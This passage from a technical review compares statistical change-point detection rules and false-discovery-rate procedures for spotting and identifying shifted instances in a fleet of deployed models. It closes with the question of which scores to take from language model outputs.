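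A bounded term can still be large. With equal weights on all $2^{100}$ sets, $\log(1/p_A)$ is about 69, which adds up to 28 hours when five instances change. If the operator knows that exactly five will change, there are only 75 million sets to weight, and the extra term is 18. The bound is then about 10.7 hours, with 3.4 hours for a known set and 7.3 hours for not knowing which set changed. That is close to the delays in the simulations below, so most of the delay in detecting a sparse change comes from not knowing which instances changed.

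Neither rule has to list the sets if the streams are independent. Suppose the weights treat each stream as changed with probability $\pi$. For a given start time, the average over all sets, including the empty one, is then a product:

$$\sum_{A} p_A\, e^{L_A(s,n)} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \big[\,1 - \pi + \pi\, e^{L_k(s,n)}\,\big].$$

For two streams, multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one for each possible set of changed streams. For a hundred streams, a product of a hundred factors therefore replaces a sum over about $10^{30}$ sets. The maximised rule also simplifies, to soft thresholding with a common start time.

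Fellouris and Sokolov tested the rules on five streams with a shift of 1 and an ARL of 100,000. When three streams changed, the averaged and maximised rules took 9.0 and 9.1 readings to detect the shift, the plain sum took 10.6, and a CUSUM given the correct set took 7.4. Five streams are too few to show much about a fleet, where noise from unchanged instances is the main problem.

### The Xie-Siegmund rule

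Xie and Siegmund use the same kind of average but estimate the size of the shift. For each stream and each candidate start time $s$, let $m = n - s + 1$ be the number of readings since then, and let

$$U_k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{i=s}^{n} X_{k,i}\right).$$

If the mean of those readings is positive and serves as the estimate of the shift, the log-likelihood ratio is $U_k^2/2$. The rule raises an alarm when

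$$\max_{s}\, \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\left(1 - p + p\, e^{U_k^2/2}\right) \ge a ,$$

where $p$ is the assumed share of changed streams. Ten readings that average 1 give $U_k = 3.16$ and therefore $U_k^2/2 = 5$, the same as the expected evidence for a known shift of 1.

The logarithm acts as a smooth form of soft thresholding. For $p = 0.1$ the two functions compare as follows:

| Evidence from one stream | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 10 |
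|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture term, p = 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2.76 | 7.70 |
| Soft thresholding, b = log 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.70 | 7.70 |

When the evidence $y$ is strong, the term $1 - p$ is negligible and the mixture term is nearly $y + \log p$, or $y - \log 10$ here. When the evidence is weak, the mixture term is about $y/10$. The mixture averages over whether each stream has changed, whereas soft thresholding classifies it as changed or unchanged.

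Fellouris and Sokolov show that $p$ is not strictly the share of changed streams in this rule, because $U_k$ cannot be negative. With $p = 1$, the formula gives the rule that maximises over all possible sets of changed streams, rather than the best rule for a change in the whole fleet. They also prove that the rule is second-order optimal for any $p$, which helps explain why Xie and Siegmund found it fairly insensitive to the choice of $p$. When 30 of 100 streams changed, the delay was 3.2 readings with $p = 0.3$ and 3.6 with $p = 0.1$. The choice matters more when very few streams change; with one changed stream, the delay was 52.3 readings with $p = 1$ and 31.6 with $p = 0.1$.

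To address this, they run the rule with two values of $p$ and act on the first alarm. For two changed streams out of 400, running $p = 0.02$ and $p = 0.33$ together took 22.9 readings, compared with 27.1 for $p = 0.1$ alone.

To limit memory, Xie and Siegmund consider only start times within the last 200 readings, which also limits how small a shift the rule can detect. A shift of $\mu$ in one stream can produce about $100\mu^2$ units of evidence in that window. By a rough calculation, the rule with $p = 0.1$ needs about 16 units from a single changed stream, so a shift below 0.4 could go undetected for a long time.

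### What a common start time is worth

One of Xie and Siegmund's variants makes it possible to measure the lost information. It assumes a known shift of 1 and uses soft thresholding at $\log 10$, exactly like one of the rules that Liu and colleagues simulated, except that all streams share a start time. Both simulations had 100 streams and an ARL of about 5,000:

| Changed streams | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
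|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate start times | 33.9 | 15.4 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Common start time | 29.1 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

The real gap is probably about one reading wider. For the plain sum, Xie and Siegmund's delays are also about one reading longer than Liu and colleagues', however many streams change, which suggests that the two papers count readings differently. If so, separate start times delay detection by around two and a half hours when five instances change.

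Without the thresholding, a common start time helps only if enough streams change. When Xie and Siegmund removed the thresholding, the alarm threshold rose from 12.4 to 41.6, and a single changed stream took 82.0 readings to detect, compared with 53.2 for the plain sum of CUSUMs. The changed stream has to supply almost all of the 41.6 units, because the unchanged ones contribute almost nothing over so many readings. With five changed streams the two rules were about equally fast, and with ten the rule with the common start time was faster, at 6.8 readings compared with 9.6.

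The advantage also depends on the streams changing together. Suppose again that an update reaches five instances at hours 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The best common start time is hour 4, which omits some changed readings from the first two instances and includes some normal readings from the last two. Compared with separate start times, this loses 6 units of evidence on average. At 2.5 units an hour, that is 2.4 hours of evidence, about the whole advantage. The objection to finished CUSUMs is therefore much weaker for a fleet that receives updates in stages.

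### Chan's detectability score

Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, derives the weight for weak evidence from the smallest change that anyone could detect. Suppose each of $K$ unchanged streams has a standard normal score. The share of scores above a high level $w$ is roughly $e^{-w^2/2}$, and by chance this share varies by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{-w^2/2}}{K}} = \frac{e^{-w^2/4}}{\sqrt{K}} .$$

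A change that adds fewer high scores than this is lost in the noise. A borderline change adds about this many at every level, as if a fraction $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the scores came from a normal distribution with variance 2, whose density falls off as $e^{-z^2/4}$. Chan's score for each stream is essentially the log-likelihood ratio for that borderline case:

$$g(U_k) = \log\left[1 + p_0\left(0.83\, e^{U_k^2/4} - 1\right)\right], \qquad p_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} .$$

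The rule adds these scores and takes the maximum over common start times, as Xie and Siegmund do. The value of $p_0$ is 0.1 for 100 streams and 0.01 for 10,000.

Chan then lets $K$ grow, with $\log\gamma$ growing as a power of $K$, and finds three ranges for the best possible delay. If more than about $\sqrt{K\log\gamma}$ streams change, detection is immediate. If fewer change but still more than about $\log\gamma$, the delay grows in proportion to $\log K$. If fewer than about $\log\gamma$ change, the delay is roughly $\log\gamma$ divided by the number of changed streams, as in the classical theory. With a suitable $p_0$, the rule achieves the best possible delay to leading order in all three ranges. For 100 streams and $\gamma = 5000$, the boundaries are about 29 and 8.5 changed streams. These are only rough guides for so few streams, though the simulated delay with 30 changed streams was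 only 2.8 readings.

Chan reports shorter delays than Xie and Siegmund in almost every case, but the comparison uses the delays printed in Xie and Siegmund's paper, which seem to be one reading too long. In Liu and colleagues' rerun, the Xie-Siegmund rule with $p = 0.1$ takes 9.2 readings to detect a change in five streams, and Chan's rule takes 9.6. Chan's rule is clearly faster only when a single stream changes, taking 26.8 readings compared with 31.1.

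Chan also applies the same idea to finished CUSUMs, replacing $U_k^2/4$ with half the CUSUM and adjusting the constant. This is another SUM-shrinkage rule, with a smooth function in place of a censoring level. The simulation with 10,000 streams, a shift of 1 and an ARL of 5,000 is therefore useful evidence about shrinkage in very large fleets:

| Changed streams | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
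| MAX | 32.7 | 18.6 | 13.9 | 11.1 |
| Plain sum of CUSUMs | 246.5 | 46.7 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Sum of shrunken CUSUMs | 39.7 | 16.7 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Detectability score, common start | 37.7 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

Shrinking removes most of the plain sum's disadvantage when a single stream changes, and using a common start time saves about three or four more readings when ten or more streams change. The CUSUMs were given the true size of the shift, while the common-start score estimated it. Chan proves that the shrunken CUSUMs can also be asymptotically optimal, but only if their assumed shift is a particular multiple, between one and two, of the true shift.

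When the changes were staggered, the common-start score lost its advantage. At a shift of 1, the shrunken CUSUMs and the common-start score both took 10.9 readings with $p_0 = 0.1$. At a shift of 0.5, even the plain sum was faster, taking 20.7 readings compared with 23.0 for the common-start score.

### Several thresholds at once

Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, avoid the search over start times by using those of the local detectors. In their method, OCD, each stream runs several CUSUMs tuned to shifts of different sizes in both directions. For each CUSUM, OCD adds up the readings of every other stream since that CUSUM's start time. If the CUSUM's own stream has changed, this start time is probably close to the true change point, so the evidence from the other streams accumulates from about the right moment.

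OCD then squares the standardised sums and adds them across all streams, which suits dense changes. It also computes a second total from only the sums above a hard threshold, which suits sparse changes. A third statistic is sensitive to strong evidence in a single stream, and OCD raises an alarm when any of the three exceeds its own limit. Memory and computation grow with the square of $K$, but not with the length of the monitoring.

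Their simulations hold the total size of the change fixed, where total size means the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. The delays below are for five changed streams out of 100:

| Total size of the change | OCD | Xie-Siegmund | Chan | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 11.9 | 36.3 |
| 1 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 42.0 | 125.9 |
| 0.5 | 174.8 | 194.3 | 163.7 | 383.1 |
| 0.25 | 583.5 | 2,147 | 1,888.8 | 970.4 |

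Chan's rule is a little faster than OCD for all but the smallest change, where OCD takes less than a third as long, probably again because of the window. At a total size of 0.25, 200 readings supply only about 6 units of evidence, well short of what the windowed rules need. OCD and sums of CUSUMs have no such limit, which is why even the plain sum is faster than the windowed rules in the last row. That row matters most to an operator worried about small, persistent shifts.

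### Shrinking the estimated shifts

"Shrinkage" can also mean shrinking the estimated shifts, as Wang and Mei do before putting them into a single likelihood ratio for the whole fleet.

The reason to do so is easiest to see in a window-limited CUSUM that covers all the streams together. Its average gain per changed reading is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat\mu_k - \mu_k)^2 .$$

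With 100 streams and a window of 50 readings, plain averages have a total squared error of 2, which lowers the statistic by one unit per reading. A shift of 1 in a single stream raises it by only half a unit, so the statistic would drift down after the change. With Wang and Mei's cutoff for small estimates set at 0.5, nearly all the unchanged streams would drop out and the loss would fall to roughly 0.01, leaving a net gain of about 0.49 per reading.

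Wang and Mei also consider linear shrinkage, which pulls every estimate towards a common value and suits changes that affect all streams in a similar way. The James-Stein estimator shrinks the averages by multiplying them all by one factor calculated from the data. The factor is close to zero when the averages are no larger than noise would produce. With three or more streams, the estimator's total expected squared error is always smaller than that of plain averages. Halme and Koivunen describe a recent version of the window-limited CUSUM that uses this estimator and can shorten the detection delay for any combination of shifts in normal data.

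If all 100 instances shift by 0.1, the total information is again half a unit per reading. James-Stein estimates from 50 readings have a total squared error of about 0.7, so the gain is about +0.15, compared with −0.5 for plain averages. A cutoff of 0.5 would remove nearly all the real shifts. Halme and Koivunen suggest running a thresholding version and a James-Stein version in parallel.

### SUM-shrinkage against the Xie-Siegmund rule

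Liu and colleagues compared their method directly with the Xie-Siegmund rule on 100 streams with unknown shifts. The true shift was 1 and the ARL was 5,000. Each soft-thresholding rule used the two-sided Lorden-Pollak statistic, and the delays are averages over 2,500 runs:

| Changed streams | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie-Siegmund, p = 1 | 52.4 | 18.3 | 11.1 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
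| Xie-Siegmund, p = 0.1 | 31.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Plain sum | 75.0 | 35.4 | 25.2 | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Soft, b = log 10 | 45.8 | 22.0 | 16.4 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Soft, b = log 100 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 14.2 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 6.4 |

Soft thresholding at $\log 100$ detects a change two readings sooner when only one stream has changed, but the Xie-Siegmund rule with $p = 0.1$ is about five readings faster when five or more have. Liu and colleagues accept that the Xie-Siegmund rule detects most changes sooner, and find this unsurprising because it uses all the raw data and far more computation.

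The comparison slightly disadvantages SUM-shrinkage, because it tested for shifts in both directions while the Xie-Siegmund rule tested only for increases. How the two methods estimate the shift probably matters too. The Lorden-Pollak estimate starts low, so it undervalues the first few readings after a change. When the shifts were known, the gap for five changed streams was only about half as large.

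### Does the computing time still matter?

Liu and colleagues' main argument against the Xie-Siegmund rule was that it is slow to compute. One simulated run without a change took about an hour and a half on their laptop. They estimated that finding a threshold by trial and error, with ten candidate values and 2,500 runs for each, would take 37,500 hours, or more than four years. The same task took about eight minutes for SUM-shrinkage.

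These times are for calibration. A run with an ARL of 5,000 lasts about 5,000 readings, so the live rule took only about a second per reading, even on 2013 hardware, which is negligible for a fleet scored hourly. With a window of 200 readings and 100 instances, the rule evaluates 20,000 mixture terms per reading, a trivial load for a modern computer.

Calibration also need not take years, because Xie and Siegmund derive a formula for the ARL that is accurate in the cases they checked. For $p = 0.1$, the threshold that the formula predicted would give an ARL of 5,000 gave 4,968 in simulation. The objection still holds when the streams do not fit the formula's assumptions and the operator has to simulate, or when the instances send thousands of readings a second.

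Newer algorithms weaken it further. *gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python package that checks a sparse grid of start times, closely spaced in the recent past and further apart before that. Unless the change came very early in the data, at least one start time on the grid falls after the change but early enough that the readings from then on include at least half the changed ones. The number of start times grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length. On one core of a MacBook Pro, the package processed 10,000 readings from each of 1,000 streams in 0.4 seconds.

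That timing is for a different statistic, which compares the means before and after each candidate change. But users can supply their own test if it needs only running sums and takes constant time to evaluate. The Xie-Siegmund sum appears to meet both conditions, so an operator could probably run it over months of data without a fixed window.

### The 2026 comparisons

Moen and colleagues also simulated detection delays on 1,000 streams with a change halfway through 1,000 readings. Their detector tracks the strongest evidence from any single stream and the total evidence across all streams, with a separate threshold for each. For the same total size of change, it found a shift in one stream more easily than a shift spread over all 1,000. They tested no other combining rule, so the simulation shows that the method is practical at this scale but not how it compares with other rules.

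Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 streams with an ARL of about 1,000: the Xie-Siegmund rule, Chan's score, OCD, two window-limited CUSUMs (one with plain estimates, one with James-Stein estimates), and the classical generalised likelihood ratio. The change affected 1, 25, 50 or all 100 streams, and the total information was always half a unit per reading. The first three methods were fastest when a single stream changed. As more streams changed, their advantage shrank and the James-Stein CUSUM became more competitive. The speed of the plain CUSUM and the generalised likelihood ratio depended fairly little on how many streams changed.

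When the total information is held fixed, each shift gets smaller as more streams change. With all 100 affected, a typical shift was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the shifts went in both directions, so an average over the fleet would have missed much of the change. This case resembles a subtle fleet-wide drift more than a bad update that shifts five instances by a full standard deviation.

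Neither 2026 comparison includes SUM-shrinkage. The 2015 simulation by Liu and colleagues is still the most direct evidence for choosing between SUM-shrinkage and the Xie-Siegmund rule, but it covers only simultaneous changes of one size in independent streams.

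## Judging each stream separately and limiting false discoveries

All the combining rules compared so far raise only a global alarm. In the running example, soft thresholding raises one about 11 hours after five of 100 instances have shifted. The operator then knows that something has changed, but not which instances to take out of service. Halme and Koivunen point out that a change in one stream can require action in that stream only. Operators drain traffic from specific instances or roll back their software, and choosing the wrong ones needlessly takes healthy instances offline.

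Chaudhuri and Fellouris (2022), in *Joint Sequential Detection and Isolation for Dependent Data Streams*, distinguish detecting that some stream is anomalous from isolating which ones are. They write that detection alone is enough when the same action is needed whichever stream is anomalous. Otherwise, the procedure must also control two isolation errors: naming an unchanged stream alongside the changed ones, and leaving out a changed one.

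### The false discovery rate and its conflict with a finite ARL

Let $N_t$ be the number of streams that a rule names as changed at time $t$, and $V_t$ the number of those that have not changed. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is

$$\text{FDR}_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V_t}{\max(N_t,\,1)}\right].$$

If a rule names five instances and one of them is healthy, the ratio is 0.2. If it names none, the ratio is zero.

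The standard way to limit the FDR to $q$ for a single batch of tests is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th p-value is at most $qr/K$, and flags the streams with the $r$ smallest p-values. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) applies this procedure to a CUSUM on each stream. A stream's p-value at a given hour is the probability that its CUSUM would be at least as high if the stream had not changed. If the streams are independent, the FDR is at most $q$ at any hour fixed in advance.

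But an operator acts as soon as the procedure flags a stream, and the data determine when that happens. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case FDR of one. If no stream ever changes, a procedure with a finite ARL still eventually flags some stream with probability one, and every stream flagged at that moment is a false discovery. Raising the ARL from 5,000 hours to 5 million delays the false report but does not lower the worst-case FDR.

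In their simulation of 100 unchanged streams with $q = 0.05$, the Gandy-Lau procedure had an FDR of about 5% at readings 100, 200 and 400, but 91% at its first report within 400 readings. The hourly significance test fails in a similar way.

One option is to give up the finite ARL, so that the procedure may never name a stream if nothing changes. Halme and Koivunen expect such procedures to have long delays, at least in the worst case, because the thresholds have to rise over time. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a version that gives less weight to later change points. With 100 streams and $q = 0.05$, it may need about 21 units of evidence to name one stream that changes at hour 1,000. At half a unit an hour, that takes 43 hours, and the required evidence keeps growing for later changes.

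### Error divided by monitoring time

Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead allow the error to grow with the time spent monitoring. They define the error over patience as

$$\text{EOP} = \sup_{\text{change points}}\; \sup_{\tau}\; \frac{\text{FDR}_\tau}{\mathbb{E}[\tau]},$$

where $\tau$ is any rule for deciding when to report, as long as it uses only the data seen so far and has a finite expected duration. If the EOP is at most $\alpha$, the FDR is at most $\alpha B$ for every reporting rule that lasts at most $B$ hours on average. An operator who wants an FDR of at most 5% over 400 hours therefore sets

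$$\alpha = \frac{0.05}{400} = 0.000125 .$$

This also guarantees an ARL of at least $1/\alpha = 8{,}000$ hours. The FDR bound reaches one at 8,000 hours, so it is only useful for a limited time. If an operator restarts the monitor every 400 hours, the bound allows an FDR of 5% in each run, which adds up to about one false report a year.

### Building an e-detector

The local statistics for this method are e-detectors. An e-detector is a non-negative process $M_t$ that starts at zero and satisfies, as long as its stream has not changed,

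$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every stopping rule $\tau$. To build one, take a non-negative factor $L_t$ for each reading whose expected value, given everything seen so far, is at most 1 before the change. Either of these recursions then gives an e-detector:

$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\,L_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad M_t = \max(M_{t-1},\, 1)\,L_t .$$

In both cases the expected value of $M_t$, given the past, is at most $M_{t-1} + 1$, so the statistic gains at most one unit an hour on average. If $L_t$ is the likelihood ratio of the latest reading, the left-hand recursion gives the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, and the logarithm of the right-hand one equals the ordinary CUSUM $W_t$ whenever $W_t$ is above zero. The Lorden-Pollak estimate also gives a valid factor, because it uses only earlier readings.

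The factor need not be a likelihood ratio. If scores before a shift are symmetric about zero, the operator can use $L_t = 1 + 0.5\,\text{sign}(X_t)$, which equals 1.5 after a positive score and 0.5 after a negative one. The operator need not know the density, and an outlier of 8 counts no more than a score of 0.1. However, detection is slower. When the mean of standard normal scores shifts by 1, the logarithm of this factor averages about 0.23 per reading, compared with 0.5 for the likelihood ratio.

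E-detectors also limit early false alarms, which an ARL guarantee alone does not. Ramdas (2026) shows in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that if nothing changes, an e-detector reaches a threshold $b$ by time $t$ with probability at most $t/b$.

### The e-d-BH rule

Sort the e-detectors of all $K$ streams from largest to smallest and write $M^{[r]}$ for the $r$-th largest. The e-d-BH rule finds

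$$r_t = \max\left\{ r : M^{[r]}_t \ge \frac{K}{\alpha r} \right\}$$

and names the $r_t$ streams with the largest values. For $K = 100$, a horizon of 400 hours and an error budget of 0.05, $K/\alpha$ is 800,000, so the threshold is $800{,}000/r$.

Suppose the four largest values are 500,000, 420,000, 200,000 and 90,000, and the rest are tiny. No stream reaches 800,000, the threshold for naming one stream alone. But the second largest value is above 400,000, the threshold for naming two, so the rule names the top two streams. The third value is below 266,667, the threshold for three, and the fourth is below 200,000, the threshold for four.

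On the logarithmic scale the thresholds are comparable with those of a CUSUM:

| Streams named | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 800,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Logarithm | 13.6 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 9.0 |

The threshold of 13.6 is $\log(100 \times 8000)$, which guarantees the MAX rule an ARL of 8,000 hours. The threshold of 9.0 is $\log 8000$, which gives the same guarantee for a single stream. Each additional name thus removes part of the increase in threshold needed to watch 100 streams at once. For five changed instances, lowering the threshold from 13.6 to 12.0 shortens the detection delay by about three hours if the statistic grows by half a unit an hour.

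The guarantee follows from the form of the threshold. If the rule flags $N$ streams, each has $M \ge K/(\alpha N)$, so each falsely flagged stream adds $1/N \le \alpha M/K$ to the share of flags that are false. Summing over the unchanged streams bounds this share by $\alpha/K$ times their total $M$. The expected value of that total is at most $K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, so the FDR is at most $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$. The streams need not be independent, but each e-detector must remain valid given the past of all of them.

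The rule can still name healthy instances, because it limits only the share of false names. Once it has correctly named ten instances, the threshold for the next is only about 73,000, and one wrong name among 20 correct ones still keeps the share below 5%. If up to five instances change, the guaranteed expected time to the first false name falls from 8,000 hours to 1,333. An operator for whom every wrong name is a serious problem can use e-d-Bonferroni, which applies the threshold of 800,000 to every stream and limits the expected number of false names. Stricter limits delay detection, a trade-off that *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) also describes for monitoring machine-learning models.

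### How long it takes to name the changed streams

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested these settings on 100 independent normal streams with a shift of 0.5, half the size in the running example. When 50 streams changed at reading 101, e-d-BH made its first report about 29 readings later, compared with 38 for a Gandy-Lau procedure adjusted to give the same protection over 400 readings. But e-d-BH's first report included only two of the 50 changed streams on average. When ten streams changed, its first report came 41 readings after the change and included an average of 1.4 of them.

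Naming most of the changed streams takes much longer. The table shows the average number of readings until a rule names at least 80% of them at the same time, over 4,000 runs:

| Rule | False report within 400 readings if nothing changes | 10 changed | 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| Separate detectors, threshold 8,000 | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |

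The separate detectors are fastest because they don't correct for watching 100 streams, but they almost always raise a false alarm within 400 readings. Of the other two methods, e-d-BH speeds up more when more streams change, because its threshold falls further.

Methods that assume a prior distribution for the change points can be faster. When the simulated changes followed the assumed prior, one such method reported after 26 readings, compared with 53 for e-d-BH, and its FDR was 3.8%. When 50 streams instead changed at reading 101, most of its first reports came before the change and its FDR was 69%. The method is therefore a considerable risk for an operator who does not know how often instances change.

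### What identification costs

A theorem in the same paper shows why identifying a changed instance takes longer than raising a global alarm. Suppose the operator must decide whether instance 7 has changed. If the streams are independent, the other 99 look the same whether or not it has, so only instance 7's own scores can help. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the shortest possible delay is therefore about $\log(1/\alpha)/I$, however many other streams have changed. With $\alpha = 0.000125$ and a shift of 1, this is 18 hours. For a global alarm with the corresponding ARL, the same kind of formula gives 3.6 hours if five known instances change.

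To measure the difference at a realistic false alarm rate, Dandapanthula and Ramdas set all thresholds for an ARL of about 1,000 and compared the time to the first alarm. They used 50 independent streams, of which 5 or 25 changed at reading 101, and averaged over 2,000 runs:

| Rule | Shift 0.4, 5 changed | Shift 0.4, 25 changed | Shift 0.75, 5 changed | Shift 0.75, 25 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
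| e-d-BH | 43.6 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Largest CUSUM | 44.0 | 27.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| Plain sum of CUSUMs | 37.2 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Xie-Siegmund, p = 0.1 | 33.9 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Chan's shrunken CUSUMs | 43.7 | 8.8 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

With five changed streams, e-d-BH takes about 30% to 40% longer than the fastest global rule. With 25, it takes more than three times as long. These figures understate the time needed to identify the changed streams, because measurement ends when e-d-BH names its first stream, with most of the changed streams still unnamed.

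With the smaller shift, the Xie-Siegmund rule and Chan's rule raised a false alarm before reading 101 in about 9% of runs, compared with about 3% for the others, even though all the rules had nearly the same ARL. Chan's rule is at a disadvantage in the first two columns because its CUSUMs assume a shift of 1, more than twice the true shift.

Chan's rule is the only form of SUM-shrinkage in this comparison, but simulations by Liu and colleagues allow an indirect comparison with another form, soft thresholding. The link is the MAX rule, shown here as the "largest CUSUM" row, which identifies the stream that triggers it and performs almost exactly like e-d-BH. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, soft thresholding at $\log 100$ was about three readings faster than MAX with five changed streams and about four readings faster with 50. This suggests that waiting for a rule to identify a first stream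 delays the alarm by about three or four hours in the running example.

### Fleets whose members join and leave

A model fleet often grows and shrinks with demand, so an instance may exist for only a few hours. Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, allow streams to join and leave at any time. The choice of active streams may depend on past data, including earlier detections, but not on future data. In their rule, SHEREF, $K$ is the largest number of streams active at once, not the total number that ever existed.

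Each stream has a Shiryaev-Roberts statistic $R_t$ that starts at zero, updates while the stream is active and stays fixed while it is away. (The preprint's displayed formula also counts possible change points from before a stream joined, but the proof uses this recursion.) SHEREF divides the statistic by the time $t$ since monitoring began and names the $r$ streams with the largest values, where $r$ is the largest number for which

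$$\frac{R^{[r]}_t}{t} \ge \frac{K}{qr} .$$

The unchanged streams together gain at most $K$ units an hour on average, because no more than $K$ are active at once. An operator who replaces thousands of instances a year but never runs more than 100 at once therefore needs a threshold for only 100 streams.

With $K = 100$ and $q = 0.05$, the threshold for $R_t$ is $2000\,t/r$. It starts below the e-d-BH threshold and matches it at hour 400, when both are $800{,}000/r$. After a year it is about 17.5 million for one name. Reaching that level takes 3.1 more units of evidence than reaching the threshold at hour 400, or six more hours for a shift of 1. A new instance has the same high threshold as an old one, because $t$ counts from the start of monitoring.

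Lee and colleagues tested the rule for 30 time steps on 100 active streams drawn from a pool of 1,000, replacing each detected stream with an unused one. The changes were large, with a shift of 3 in one of the two models. At a target of 5%, the highest FDR in that model was only 0.5%, so the rule was much stricter than necessary. A boosted version multiplies the statistics by a factor calculated from their normal distribution. This raised the FDR to 4.5% and cut the total delay from 547 to 311 stream-steps, but the boosted version's guarantee requires scores that are independent over time and positively dependent across streams.

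SHEREF guarantees an FDR of at most 5% at each fixed hour, but this guarantee does not cover reports made as soon as a stream is named. With a fixed set of 100 unchanged streams, Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured an FDR of 0.15% at reading 400 but 5.9% at the first report. The gap is far smaller than for the Gandy-Lau procedure.

The e-d-BH guarantee should extend to a changing fleet. Ramdas describes e-detectors whose allowance grows with the number of samples collected instead of elapsed time. If at most $K$ instances are active at once, their combined allowance grows by at most $K$ an hour, and the e-d-BH proof appears to hold with $K$ as the cap. This is an inference, and it covers only the streams still named at the time of the report. Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave open how to count errors when an operator permanently removes named streams.

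### Raising the alarm first and naming later

A global alarm is useful because moderate evidence in several streams can be convincing in total before it is convincing in any one of them. With soft thresholding at $\log 100$, five changed instances trigger the alarm when their CUSUMs average about 6.3, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 500 each. To name all five, e-d-BH needs 160,000 each, or 12.0 on the logarithmic scale. If the evidence in each stream grows by half a unit an hour on that scale, naming them takes about 11 hours longer. The extra time is partly due to the stricter guarantee, but an operator who could have acted on a global alarm still loses it by waiting for names.

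Summing the e-detectors gives little of this head start. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a global rule that raises an alarm when the sum of the $M$ values reaches $K/\alpha$, which can happen before e-d-BH flags any stream. While e-d-BH flags none, the $r$-th largest value is below $K/(\alpha r)$, so the sum is below $1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1{100} \approx 5.2$ times the alarm threshold. The global rule's lead is therefore at most $\log 5.2 \approx 1.6$ units of evidence. SUM-shrinkage gains more because it adds logarithms, so five moderate values count for much more than one.

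An operator can use both kinds of rule in sequence. *Estimation of common change point and isolation of changed panels* (Wu, 2019) tested one such design on 100 streams with a shift of 0.5. The sum of the Shiryaev-Roberts statistics triggers the global alarm, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then flags individual streams based on their CUSUMs at that moment. With five changed streams, an FDR target of 20% and an ARL of 5,000, the alarm came after 43 readings. On average, 18.5% of the flagged streams had not changed, and the procedure missed 26.5% of those that had. With an ARL of 1,000, the alarm came ten readings earlier, but the share missed rose to 42% because less evidence had built up in each stream. These figures exclude runs with a false global alarm, in which every flagged stream would be a false discovery.

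None of these studies tested the same design with SUM-shrinkage. By a rough calculation for the running example, naming five instances would require CUSUMs of about 4.0 at the time of the alarm with a 20% target, and about 5.4 with a 5% target. The changed instances' CUSUMs average 6.3 with a standard deviation of about 3, so about a quarter would fall short with the 20% target and about two-fifths with the 5% target.

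Taking more readings after the alarm reduces the number of changed streams missed. In *Inference in high-dimensional online changepoint detection*, Chen, Wang and Samworth (2021) give a method that can collect a few more readings after a global alarm from OCD or a similar rule, before it estimates which streams changed. They prove that with high probability the estimate contains no unchanged stream, even without the extra readings.

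Running SUM-shrinkage and e-d-BH side by side on the same CUSUMs seems sensible. The e-d-BH guarantee holds even when the reporting time is chosen from the data, so the operator could ask which instances have changed when the global alarm sounds or twelve hours later without exceeding the error budget. The global alarm could trigger steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing a rollout, while the operator would remove an instance only after e-d-BH identified it. The operator could also score every instance every ten minutes after the alarm. If successive scores remained independent, the 11-hour wait to identify instances would shrink to about two hours, though the error budget would then have to be measured in scores instead of hours.

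## What can be measured on each deployed model

Every rule so far assumes a stream of readings whose distribution under normal behaviour is known. A temperature sensor produces such readings directly, but a language model produces text, so the operator has to choose what to ask and which number to take from the answer. The general recipe in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) is to turn each completed interaction (prompt, response and any feedback) into one score, then run a change detector on the scores. Xie does not propose a universal score.

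The choice of score may matter more than the choice of detector. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a CUSUM within single answers to detect when a model starts making things up. Most of the method's advantage over a linear baseline came from better per-token scores, and only about a quarter came from accumulating them over time.

### Signals from the first token

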